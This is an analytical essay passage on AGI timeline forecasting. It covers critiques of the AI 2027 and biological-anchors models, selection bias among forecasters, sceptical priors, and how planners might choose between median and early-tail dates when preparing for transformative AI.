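titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, found a much more direct way for a conclusion to enter through an assumption. The models behind *AI 2027* forecast a "superhuman coder", an AI that does an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply as a person. The simpler of the two models extended METR's 80% time horizon, then about 15 minutes, until it reached a chosen threshold. Lifland set that threshold at ten years and his co-forecaster set it at a month and a half.

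Both forecasters gave about 40% probability to a curve on which the first doubling takes 4.5 months and every later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The time needed for n doublings is then:

months = 4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) ÷ 0.1

As n grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero, so the total time approaches 45 months but never exceeds it. Infinitely many doublings fit into less than four years, so the choice of threshold hardly matters. The table compares this curve with steady doublings. It counts ten years of work as 20,000 hours and leaves out any further speed-up from AI helping with research.

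| Start and threshold | Doublings needed | Steady 4.5-month doublings | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes to 1.5 months | 10 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 15 minutes to 10 years | 16 | 73 months | 37 months |
| 15 nanoseconds to 10 years | 52 | 234 months | 45 months |

According to titotal, a Reddit user ran the published code with a starting time horizon of 15 nanoseconds and still got a median of 2035 for the superhuman coder. One of the forecasters replied that they would have thought such rapid acceleration much less likely if AI had started from a lower level, so they had in effect tuned the curve to the present horizon. This is a fair defence of their judgement, but it also confirms that their judgement produced most of the result, rather than the measured horizon.

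titotal raised further objections to the same models. The curve that the forecasters called "exponential" also accelerated, because they assumed that AI would speed up research in every scenario. Run backwards, that assumption implied that AI progress was already about two-thirds faster than in 2022, although one of the forecasters had estimated a speed-up of only 3–30%. The write-up of the second model fitted a curve to scores on a machine-learning benchmark, but the simulation took the date for that step from the forecasters' own estimates.

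The data could not have determined the shape of the curve. METR had 11 data points at the time, and titotal fitted two accelerating curves to them, each with three adjustable numbers. Both matched the points closely, but by 2030 one reached an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. titotal then drew six defensible curves, without endorsing any of them. On these curves, the superhuman coder was anywhere from less than a year to ten years away, or never arrived. Two of the six reached the lower threshold in mid-2026, and that date has passed without a superhuman coder.

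Most of the six curves reach the threshold within ten years, which titotal attributes to three shared assumptions: current trends will continue, superhuman coding is possible in the near future, and METR's time horizons are a reasonable measure of progress. Variety among curves is weak evidence if everyone who draws one makes the same assumptions.

Still, the mixture gives a substantial chance without the accelerating curve. *The practical value of flawed models*, a response to titotal, says its author had already set the chance of such growth to about zero when trying out the code, because it looked suspicious. Another reader took the AI Futures Project's December 2025 model, made the time horizon grow at a steady exponential rate relative to computing power, and got a median of 2042 for the Automated Coder. A lognormal with that median and σ = 1 gives about a 34% chance by the end of 2036.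 Replacing 70% with 34% lowers the equal-weight mixture from 32% to 20%.

A milder version of the same complaint applies to ordinary right-skewed forecasts, because their most likely year comes early. With a 30-year median, the lognormal with σ = 1 gives a 14% chance within ten years. A constant annual chance, which makes the first year the most likely, gives 21%, and an even spread over 60 years gives 17%. A triangular curve that rises from zero to a peak at 30 years and falls back to zero at 60 gives 6%. The early peak accounts for perhaps half of a sceptic's ten-year figure, but the figure isn't negligible without it.

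### Models built from guesses

The blogger nostalgebraist made a similar complaint about Cotra's biological-anchors model, arguing that despite its apparent complexity, its forecast mostly came from assuming that Moore's Law, the steady improvement in computing hardware, would continue. The model gave transformative AI a 34% chance by 2100 if hardware stayed at its 2020 level, 52% if computing became about 900 times cheaper, and 78% under the report's own assumption of a several-million-fold improvement.

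A defender, who disclosed that he was married to Cotra, answered that a range of several million in one input is enormous, and that changing that input affects the chance of transformative AI by 2100 much more than the chance within ten or twenty years. Alexander replied in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* that every forecast has background assumptions, such as that no meteor hits the Earth, and that a model can still be useful once people accept them.

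Cotra's low estimate of progress in algorithms turned out to matter, but neither side was arguing mainly about it. Nostalgebraist had noted, almost as an aside, that Cotra said she spent the least time on that part. Together with some smaller errors, the low estimate led Cotra and Davidson to expect the computing power available for training, adjusted for better algorithms, to grow 3.6-fold a year. According to Alexander, it actually grew 10.7-fold a year. When the analyst John Crox reran Davidson's version of the model with the measured rates, it gave 2030 as the date for AGI. When Cotra tested how sensitive her results were to the inputs, she had found less than a 10% chance of a date as early as today's typical median forecast.

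Her guesses were as subjective as any in *AI 2027*, but they made the forecast later. She deliberately assumed slower progress than her sources showed, because she thought general ability would be harder to improve than performance on narrow benchmarks. Karnofsky suggested in a post on Cold Takes that the model's dates might instead be too early, because it treats computing power as the only major obstacle and there are probably others.

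*A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* argues that Cotra's model should not have reduced anyone's uncertainty by much, because its estimates of the computation required spanned more than 20 factors of ten. Spreading the probability evenly over 20 factors gives each one about 5%. Growth of 3.6-fold a year covers 5.6 factors in ten years, for a probability of 28%, and growth of 10.7-fold covers 10.3 factors, for 51%. This rough calculation starts from near-ignorance about what AGI needs and uses an assumed rate of growth to get a probability for the decade. Slower growth would lower that probability in proportion.

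Nostalgebraist's criticism of *AI 2027* went further, arguing that readers who doubted that AI would soon set off an intelligence explosion, in which it rapidly improves itself, would find no new reason to believe it in the models. Lifland has denied that the models assume an explosion. Many of the simulations don't contain one, the 90th percentile for superintelligence falls after 2100, and anyone can enter other values and get a chance below 50%. This is a good answer to the charge of circularity, but not to the complaint that the default values come from people who already thought an explosion likely.

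Bouchard drew the strongest conclusion, arguing in a comment under *AI Risk timelines* that many crucial inputs to the *AI 2027* model are "the subjective, intuitive guesses of the authors", so its outputs are largely guesses too. She also said that their modelling decisions seemed to have largely built in the headline result. The forecasters accept part of this. They say that nobody can account for every important factor without estimating some by intuition, and that publishing the guesses lets other people challenge them. They paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes but maintained that the main conclusion survived.

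Bouchard is right that such a model's output is a statement of what its authors believe, so a person who has already counted Kokotajlo's opinion should not count his model as further evidence. The mixture counts his opinion once. The weight that opinion deserves depends on his record and on how well he supports his guesses. So far, AI has progressed somewhat more slowly than he predicted.

### Did the experts choose themselves?

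People who think AGI may be near have more reason to study it and publish forecasts than people who think the idea is silly. Suppose that, of 100 equally competent people, 10 would give AGI a 70% chance by 2036, 30 would give it 25%, and 60 would give it 2%. Their average is about 16%. If half of the first group, a tenth of the second, and a fiftieth of the third publish their forecasts, the average published forecast is about 46%, even though nobody has lied or reasoned badly.

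Correcting for this by giving the sceptics 60% of the weight assumes that people form their views before they study the subject. But some start with an open mind and change their view because of what they find. If that were the main reason for the difference, the correction would discount the judgement of the best-informed people. Nobody has measured how much of the difference comes from each cause.

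Some evidence also comes from people who didn't choose to join the debate. AI Impacts contacted thousands of researchers for its surveys because they had published in leading venues, and their answers imply a chance of 11% or 39% by 2036, depending on the question. The LEAP experts give AGI about a 13% chance. These panels have their own biases, but relying on them alone would keep the chance above 10%.

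Money may also distort the published opinions. One commenter on Chappell's argument said that AI companies have some reason not to overpromise, because they could permanently lose credibility. Another replied that OpenAI and similar companies must always claim that AGI is close, whatever they believe, because they could otherwise go bankrupt. Both incentives are real, and a cautious person can give company executives' opinions no weight. Leaving them out changes the mixture little, because researchers outside the companies hold all three of its views.

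### Does the argument ignore people who expect centuries?

Forecasters who publish distributions have dates in mind, so any collection of their work tends to leave out people who think AGI will take centuries or never arrive. But the 2% view in the mixture is already close to theirs. A constant 2% chance per decade implies a median arrival time of about 340 years.

The commenter on Chappell's argument puts the chance for any single decade far below 1%, wants an even lower figure, and sees almost no evidence that ours is an exception. Neural networks and the methods for training them are decades old, and the only major recent invention is the 2017 Transformer. Nobody knows how many steps remain, and the progress so far doesn't mean there are only a few.

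How far this prior should move depends on how strong the evidence from recent progress is. Suppose the prior is 0.1% for the coming decade, and progress as striking as today's always occurs in the decade before superintelligence but in only 1% of other decades. Seeing such progress then raises the chance to about 9%. If it occurs in 10% of other decades, the chance rises only to about 1%. Chappell suggested imagining a list, drawn up at the end of history, of the 50 or 100 greatest periods of breakthrough in computer science before superintelligence. He thinks it would not be credible to deny that our period belongs on it.

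The commenter answered that everything depends on whether current technology is relevant to superintelligence, and that it isn't. On that view the striking progress is no more likely just before superintelligence than at any other time, so the chance stays at 0.1%. But keeping it there requires near-certainty that current methods are irrelevant. Someone who is 90% sure of this, and thinks that otherwise the progress raises the chance to 9%, gets about 1% overall, ten times the starting figure.

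Adding more people who expect transformative AI to take centuries also doesn't change the mixture much. If they give it zero chance within a decade, and the other three views share the remaining weight equally, their view needs about 69% of the weight to bring the total below 10% and about 97% to bring it below 1%.

### Confident long timelines need a prior too

*Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, by the blogger thezvi, praised titotal's work but argued that most other claims in the debate would fail the same scrutiny sooner. The commenter's prior is a good example. A chance far below 1% in every decade implies a median wait of more than 690 years, and the commenter gave no argument for a wait that long. Like the first-trial probability in Davidson's model, the prior is an assumption about how hard superintelligence is to achieve, but Davidson stated his assumption and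 compared it with past technologies.

Appeals to the burden of proof have the same problem. Both the commenter and Bouchard's side say that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. A defender of Chappell replied that AGI within a hundred years is not an extraordinary claim, since technology can change quickly over a few decades, as aviation did between 1900 and 1960. Whether arrival within ten years is extraordinary depends on how long one expected the whole task to take, which is what is in dispute.

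Alexander calls a related error the Safe Uncertainty Fallacy, in which people notice that a forecast could be wrong and conclude that they can go on believing nothing unusual will happen. The flaws that titotal found in *AI 2027* don't support that conclusion. titotal thought that even the model's wide spread of dates severely understated the uncertainty, and declined to offer a rival forecast. Someone who takes this position consistently has no grounds for a probability of either 60% or 0.1%.

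The reply shows that a figure near zero needs as much defence as one near 70%. But showing that a sceptic's prior is unsupported doesn't support a high forecast, and a person can suspend judgement and give no probability. The sceptic also has some evidence that the forecasters lack, since most predicted breakthroughs in AI research took longer than their early supporters hoped.

### Which premises can the argument do without?

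Each row shows what happens to the equal-weight average of 32% if we accept one or more of the critics' points. The weights of 10%, 30% and 60% come from the example with 100 people.

| What the critics get | Chance by the end of 2036 |
|---|---|
| A fourth view of exactly 0%, with a quarter of the weight | 24% |
| No accelerating growth, so 70% becomes 34% | 20% |
| Geometric averaging | 20% |
| Weights of 10 / 30 / 60 | 16% |
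| Only half of the arrivals change the world in time | 16% |
| The 70% view gets no weight | 13.5% |
| Weights of 10 / 30 / 60 and no accelerating growth | 12% |
| The same, and only half of the arrivals change the world in time | 6% |
| The same, with geometric averaging as well | 3% |

If the argument drops any one of accelerating growth, the *AI 2027* models or the whole group of forecasters who expect AGI soon, the total stays at 10% or more. But several concessions together, each of which a reasonable person might make, can take it below 10%. For example, a critic who grants that current methods may work, but doubts the choice of experts and expects slow economic effects, can defend a figure of about 6% for transformative AI without being dogmatic.

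To get from there to well below 1%, the critic must also reject the moderate forecasts near 25%, which come mostly from surveys, expert panels and sceptics of current methods who were willing to name a date. The argument therefore depends most on the premise that these moderates are at least as likely to be right as someone who is nearly certain that AGI is far off. This premise doesn't assume that AGI is near, but it does require some trust in people whose AGI forecasts have not yet been proved right or wrong.

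## Should the median or the early tail guide plans and headlines?

People who accept a wide forecast still have to choose a date to plan for, and usually a date to tell others. Most choose the median or a date from the early tail, such as the 10th percentile. In Ord's distribution, the median is 2038 and the 10th percentile is 2029.

### One distribution, two messages

Two people who both accept Ord's distribution can make different claims about timing and both be right. One can warn that AI could transform the world within three years, since Ord puts the chance of that at 10%. The other can say that 10 to 20 years is more likely, since a smooth curve through his published figures puts the chance of arrival in that period at roughly 19%.

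Ord thinks much of the public disagreement about timelines comes from a difference in focus. People who worry about catastrophe, and people who promote AI, talk about the next few years because an early arrival would matter so much. More conservative people talk about which dates are likeliest. The conservative claim also depends on the wording. If "a few years" means five, the chance is 20%, and the early and late periods are about equally likely.

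Survey results can also support different headlines. The forum post *Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told* reports that the median expert gives full automation a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. Another writer could use the same figures to report that experts see a one-in-five chance of full automation within just over twenty years.

### Choosing a date to be ready

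Ord warns that a government can't use uncertainty as an excuse to pick whichever date suits it. A mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year shouldn't carry on as normal just because the volcano will probably stay quiet. The right response depends on how bad it would be to prepare too early or too late.

Suppose a government is drawing up an emergency plan for transformative AI. Each year that the plan comes after the AI costs L, and each year that it is ready before the AI costs E, because the staff and money could have done something else. Consider putting off the plan by one more year. If AI has already arrived, the delay costs L, and if it hasn't, the delay saves E. Delay is worthwhile until the chance that AI has arrived, F, reaches the point where F × L equals (1 − F) × E. The best date to be ready is therefore the one at which:

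F = E ÷ (E + L)

If being late is nine times as bad as being early, the best date to plan for is the 10th percentile. The median is best only if the two are equally bad.

| Cost of a year late, compared with a year early | Percentile to plan for | Kokotajlo, as of March 2026 | Ord | LEAP experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 times | 10th | 2027 | 2029 | about 2035 |
| 4 times | 20th | about 2028 | early 2031 | 2039 |
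| the same | 50th | 2030 | 2038 | about 2057 |

The three forecasts concern different events, so the columns are only roughly comparable. Their medians span 27 years, but their 10th percentiles span only about eight. People who disagree by decades about the median could therefore agree on most of the preparations that should be ready by the mid-2030s, provided they agree that preparing too late would do great harm.

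However, the width a forecaster chooses for the curve affects the 10th percentile more than the median. If the median is 30 years away, the lognormal curves with σ of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 put the 10th percentile 16, 8 and 4 years away. Anyone who plans by the early tail relies on the part of the forecast with the least evidence.

The formula also assumes that each further year of lateness does the same harm, whereas a one-time catastrophe does its harm all at once. If being unprepared on arrival costs a fixed amount C, paying E to stay prepared for a year is worthwhile when the chance of arrival that year, multiplied by C, exceeds E. Ord's figures imply a chance of about 3.5% in each of the first three years and about 6% in each of the next two. Preparing immediately is therefore worthwhile if C is more than about 30 times E. If C is only 20 times E, the government can wait until 2029.

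### The 10% date as a deadline

In *AGI x-risk timelines*, Colbourn (2022) argued that forecasters should headline the date by which AGI has a 10% chance of arriving, and that this date should be the deadline for making AI safe. He thought planning around a median decades away gambled with everyone's lives. He proposed treating a 10% chance within ten years as "crunch time", and compared the situation to astronomers seeing a 10% chance that an alien spacecraft was on its way.

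When a reader objected that Karnofsky's "more than 10%" covered 14 years, not ten, Colbourn replied that this meant perhaps 6% or 7% within ten years, and that this would not change what he did. The 10% is therefore a rough indication of how much risk he will tolerate, and he did not calculate it from costs.

In January 2026 Colbourn updated the argument in *AI Risk timelines*. The 10% date was now the end of that year, and the task to finish by then was a global treaty banning superintelligent AI. He added that if the right date was 2027, the situation would be only slightly less urgent. A treaty within a year would be very hard to achieve. When the best date is sooner than anyone can be ready, the cost rule implies only that work should start at once, and it doesn't determine how much to spend on speed.

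A reader of the 2026 post doubted that AGI had a 10% chance of arriving that year, or a 10% chance of causing doom if it did. The reader still ranked AI risk among the most important things to work on, so people can favour preparation without accepting Colbourn's headline.

### Where does extra work do the most good?

Greenblatt agreed with Ord that forecasts should be broad but argued that most people should still focus on early arrival, because the same effort changes the outcome more in that case. If AI comes soon, fewer people will have worked on the problem, the danger is greater, and planning is easier because the world will be more like today's. He expects work aimed at early arrival to remain useful if AI comes late, and thinks work aimed at late arrival would be less useful if AI comes early.

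Cotton-Barratt made an older version of this argument in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015). Other things being equal, he preferred early work and work on risks that might come early, because extra work on a problem brings diminishing returns and more people will work on these risks later. He suspected that the field was neglecting scenarios in which AI comes soon, though he considered them relatively unlikely. But if most of the field has since followed his advice, the next person may do more good by preparing for later scenarios, because fewer people are working on them.

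A post on the blog Multiplier shows how much the choice of method matters. In its example, someone is deciding whether to spend 2027 and 2028 on a master's degree in public policy, which would make their work 40% more effective from 2029 through 2036. The post first compares the two options by years of work before a median date at the end of 2033. It then replaces those years with the share of important decisions about AI that fall in each period, which Greenblatt estimated at 15% before 2029, 25% from 2029 to 2032, 20% from 2033 to 2036 and 40% later. Finally, compared with work from 2029 to 2036, it gives work before 2029 three times the leverage and work after 2036 a third of the leverage.

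| What the planner counts | Start work now | Take the degree |
|---|---|---|
| Years before the median | 7 | 5 × 1.4 = 7 |
| Share of important decisions | 60% | 45% × 1.4 = 63% |
| The same share, adjusted for leverage | 87% | 44% × 1.4 = 61% |

The median gives a tie between the degree and starting now, the decisions slightly favour the degree, and leverage strongly favours starting now. Multiplier says the factor of three may be totally wrong, since it comes from a survey question about something slightly different. In this example, though, starting now is better as long as work before 2029 has more than 1.2 times the leverage of work in the following eight years.

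Greenblatt's estimates also show that many important decisions can come well after an early median date. He gives the full automation of AI research a 50% chance by about March 2031, yet he puts 40% of the important decisions after 2036. People will still have to decide how to use powerful AI after it arrives.

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) disputes the general claim that early scenarios deserve more weight. It compares worlds in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045, setting aside how likely each one is. The value of preventing an AI takeover is the reduction in risk multiplied by how well the future would go without a takeover. The paper roughly estimates that this future is worth 30–50% more with automation in 2035 than in 2027. Cutting takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 world would therefore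 do as much good as cutting it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 world.

Forethought thinks that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately probably pass this test. It is less convinced about funders, who would struggle to spend tens of billions of dollars effectively before the end of 2027, and suggests they plan for dates nearer 2035. Some work, such as preventing coups, aims to improve the future if humanity avoids an AI takeover. Forethought tentatively recommends planning this work for dates around 2045, because the researchers think humanity is more likely to avoid a takeover if AI comes later. They describe many of their inputs as "illegible guesses", and say that the same exercise on another day could have put the highest value on the shortest timelines. Their numbers are weak, but the division of labour is sensible, because a researcher and a foundation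 with the same forecast can have good reasons to prepare for different years.

### Projects that take years to pay off

Ord agrees that governments, academics and civil society should hedge more by giving early arrival more attention than its probability alone would justify. He thinks the people who already work on AI risk hedge strongly, and may have gone further and bet on early arrival. They probably undervalue projects that need five years or more.

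His example is a book that would take about five years to plan, sell, write, publish and have an effect. He gives transformative AI a 1 in 5 chance of arriving within five years. If the book would be worthless in that case and keep its full value otherwise, its expected value is 80% of what it would be if AI were not a concern. Someone who treated the 10% date, 2029, as a hard deadline would abandon the book because there isn't enough time, while someone who used the median as the deadline would count the book's full value.

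The forum post *Enough about AI timelines* describes people who mistakenly treat the median as the moment when work stops mattering. They abandon projects that might peak in 2029, even though a project can also do good before it peaks. They then spend months looking for faster projects, which usually turn out worse.

Ord guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it remains the best about half the time after allowing for AI timelines. A person's best option is often several times better than the next, so a 20% discount may not change the order. In 2009 he co-founded Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate to effective charities, and more than 10,000 people have since joined. But he accepts that work on AI safety may be more valuable now because fewer people are doing it, and that this can outweigh the risk of finishing too late.

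Greenblatt and Ord disagree partly because their forecasts differ. On Greenblatt's figures, a five-year project has an even chance of finishing after AI research is fully automated, and under Ord's assumption it would keep only half its value. They also disagree about what the field is doing now. One reader of Ord's essay saw almost no reports explaining how to solve problems other than alignment if AI came soon, and concluded that the field hedges too little. Nobody seems to have measured how much of its effort the field devotes to each possible arrival date.

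### Can one distribution guide a decision?

The cost rule needs a single distribution. A reviewer of Davidson's report thought this was the wrong way to represent so much uncertainty. The reviewer also thought the probability of AGI by 2036 was not very interesting in itself, but mattered because it affects what people should do, and the report said little about decisions. A single probability also doesn't show whether a coin is fair or its bias is unknown.

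The reviewer preferred to keep several distributions, give each a weight, and choose the action whose largest weighted regret is smallest. Regret is how much worse an action does than the best one available. Davidson illustrated the difference in a reply, using a choice about investing in AI safety research.

| | AGI is near | AGI is far away |
|---|---|---|
| Invest | 3 | 0 |
| Don't invest | 1 | 1 |

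Suppose there are five equally weighted forecasts, and only one says that AGI is near. Investing has a payoff of 3 if AGI is near and 0 otherwise, while not investing has a payoff of 1 either way. The average payoff from investing is 3 ÷ 5, or 0.6, so a person who maximises the average doesn't invest. They would invest only if the chance that AGI is near were above one in three. A person who follows the regret rule does invest, because investing falls short of the better choice by at most 1, while not investing can fall short by 2.

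The regret rule therefore favours preparing for early arrival even when most forecasts are against it. Adding 95 more forecasts that put AGI far away would change nothing, as long as all 100 had equal weight, because the rule depends on the worst case and not on how many forecasts agree. This keeps the majority from overriding a warning, but it also lets one eccentric forecast determine the plan. Preventing that depends on the weights. If the early forecast had less than half the weight of each of the others, the rule would also favour not investing.

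Davidson answered that he had wanted to start with the simplest analysis. He said that comparing the rules would require listing the possible actions and what each would achieve at every arrival date, which he called exciting work for someone else to do.

### How far can unlikely dates pull a plan?

The same rule for weighing lateness against earliness can lead to dates before the 10th percentile. If being late is 99 times as bad as being early, the date to plan for is the 1st percentile. At 999 times, it is the date by which transformative AI has a 1 in 1,000 chance of arriving. Someone who counts human extinction as the result of being late can therefore justify dropping everything else to prepare for almost any date, however early.

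This is a mistake because L should include only the harm that being ready would prevent. If a plan would cut the chance of extinction by one percentage point, the expected loss from not having it is a hundredth of the loss from extinction. That may still be enormous, but it lets us compare the plan with others, including ones for later dates. E also rises when people rush, since hurried work is more expensive and often worse.

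Another safeguard is to ask where the small probability came from. Bouchard replied to *AI Risk timelines* that its view was no more credible than the claim that possibly hostile aliens have a 10% chance of arriving this year. Colbourn answered that his 10% came from thousands of forecasters on prediction sites who were outside the effective altruism movement. That is a better source than one person's hunch, although the sites' questions do not measure general ability well. A planner who uses the early tail should be stricter about evidence than one who uses the median, because a small error in the tail can move the date by years.

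One defender of current work to reduce AI risk argues that a 10% chance of transformative AI this decade justifies the spending, because the work involves only a few hundred people and a few hundred million dollars a year. Critics reply that the same resources might reduce the risk of nuclear war, and that some proposed remedies could do harm. If the AI would never have been dangerous, a law that paused it would slow economic growth and perhaps medical progress for no safety benefit.

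These are good reasons to raise E, but they change the date less than one might expect. If the value of the alternatives doubled E, a ratio of nine to one would become 4.5 to one, and the target would move from the 10th to the 18th percentile, or from 2029 to late 2030 on Ord's distribution. The objection is stronger against the total amount spent, which the rule does not determine.

### When the named year passes

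Ord worries that people hear a single year as a promise. When it passes without incident, they may dismiss both the person who named it and the wider community. The reception of *AI 2027* suggests that this can happen before the year begins. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) named the scenario after their most likely year. In November 2025, seven months after publication, they added a note saying that they did not know exactly when AGI would be built and that their medians were somewhat later.

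When Kokotajlo's group published later dates, a *Guardian* report spread through the world's press. In Romania, Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând* said that the end was coming later. In Croatia, tportal's *AI apokalipsa se odgađa* said that the author had changed his mind and moved the deadline. In Turkey, TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın eski uzmanından itiraf* called the news a confession. The Antena 3 and tportal articles mentioned that 2027 had been the most likely year, but their headlines did not. Kokotajlo wrote that his timelines were already longer than 2027 when the scenario was published and were now a little longer. The AI Futures Project has since put progress at about 75% of the scenario's pace.

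One reader of Ord's essay thought the team should have chosen a year between 2028 and 2030, because the public would treat 2027 as a failed prophecy. Lifland defended naming a scenario after its most likely year, as long as that year falls between roughly the 15th and 85th percentiles and the authors are open about it. Another reader thought it was sensible to warn people about a serious risk that might come sooner than they expect, even if it probably won't.

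Late dates can mislead too. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most. Company leaders were generally slightly too optimistic, and when they said "six months", six to 18 months was a better estimate. Because these were short-range forecasts about what AI could do, they don't show whether 2029 or 2038 is the better date for transformative AI. But they suggest that a cautious-sounding late date can also damage a forecaster's credibility.

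A 10% date is especially awkward as a headline, because even a perfect forecaster should expect such dates to pass without transformative AI nine times out of ten. On Ord's distribution, the 10% date is in 2029. If transformative AI hasn't arrived by then, the new 10% date is around the beginning of 2031, and if that passes too, the next is in late 2032. A campaign that always announced the current 10% date would seem to postpone its deadline about every two years, even though its underlying forecast had not changed.

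The median alone doesn't show the early risk, so a headline needs at least two dates. A reader told Ord that distributions meant little to his friends, and that "between 2030 and 2040" struck people as uselessly vague. Ord suggested saying that leading forecasters consider arrival before 2030 possible and think that AI will probably arrive by 2040. His own distribution gives about a 14% chance before 2030 and 53% by 2040, so "probably" is only just accurate. A more exact version is "about one in ten by 2029, even odds by 2038, and it could take a century". That gives an audience an early date to prepare for and a warning not to treat it as a prediction.
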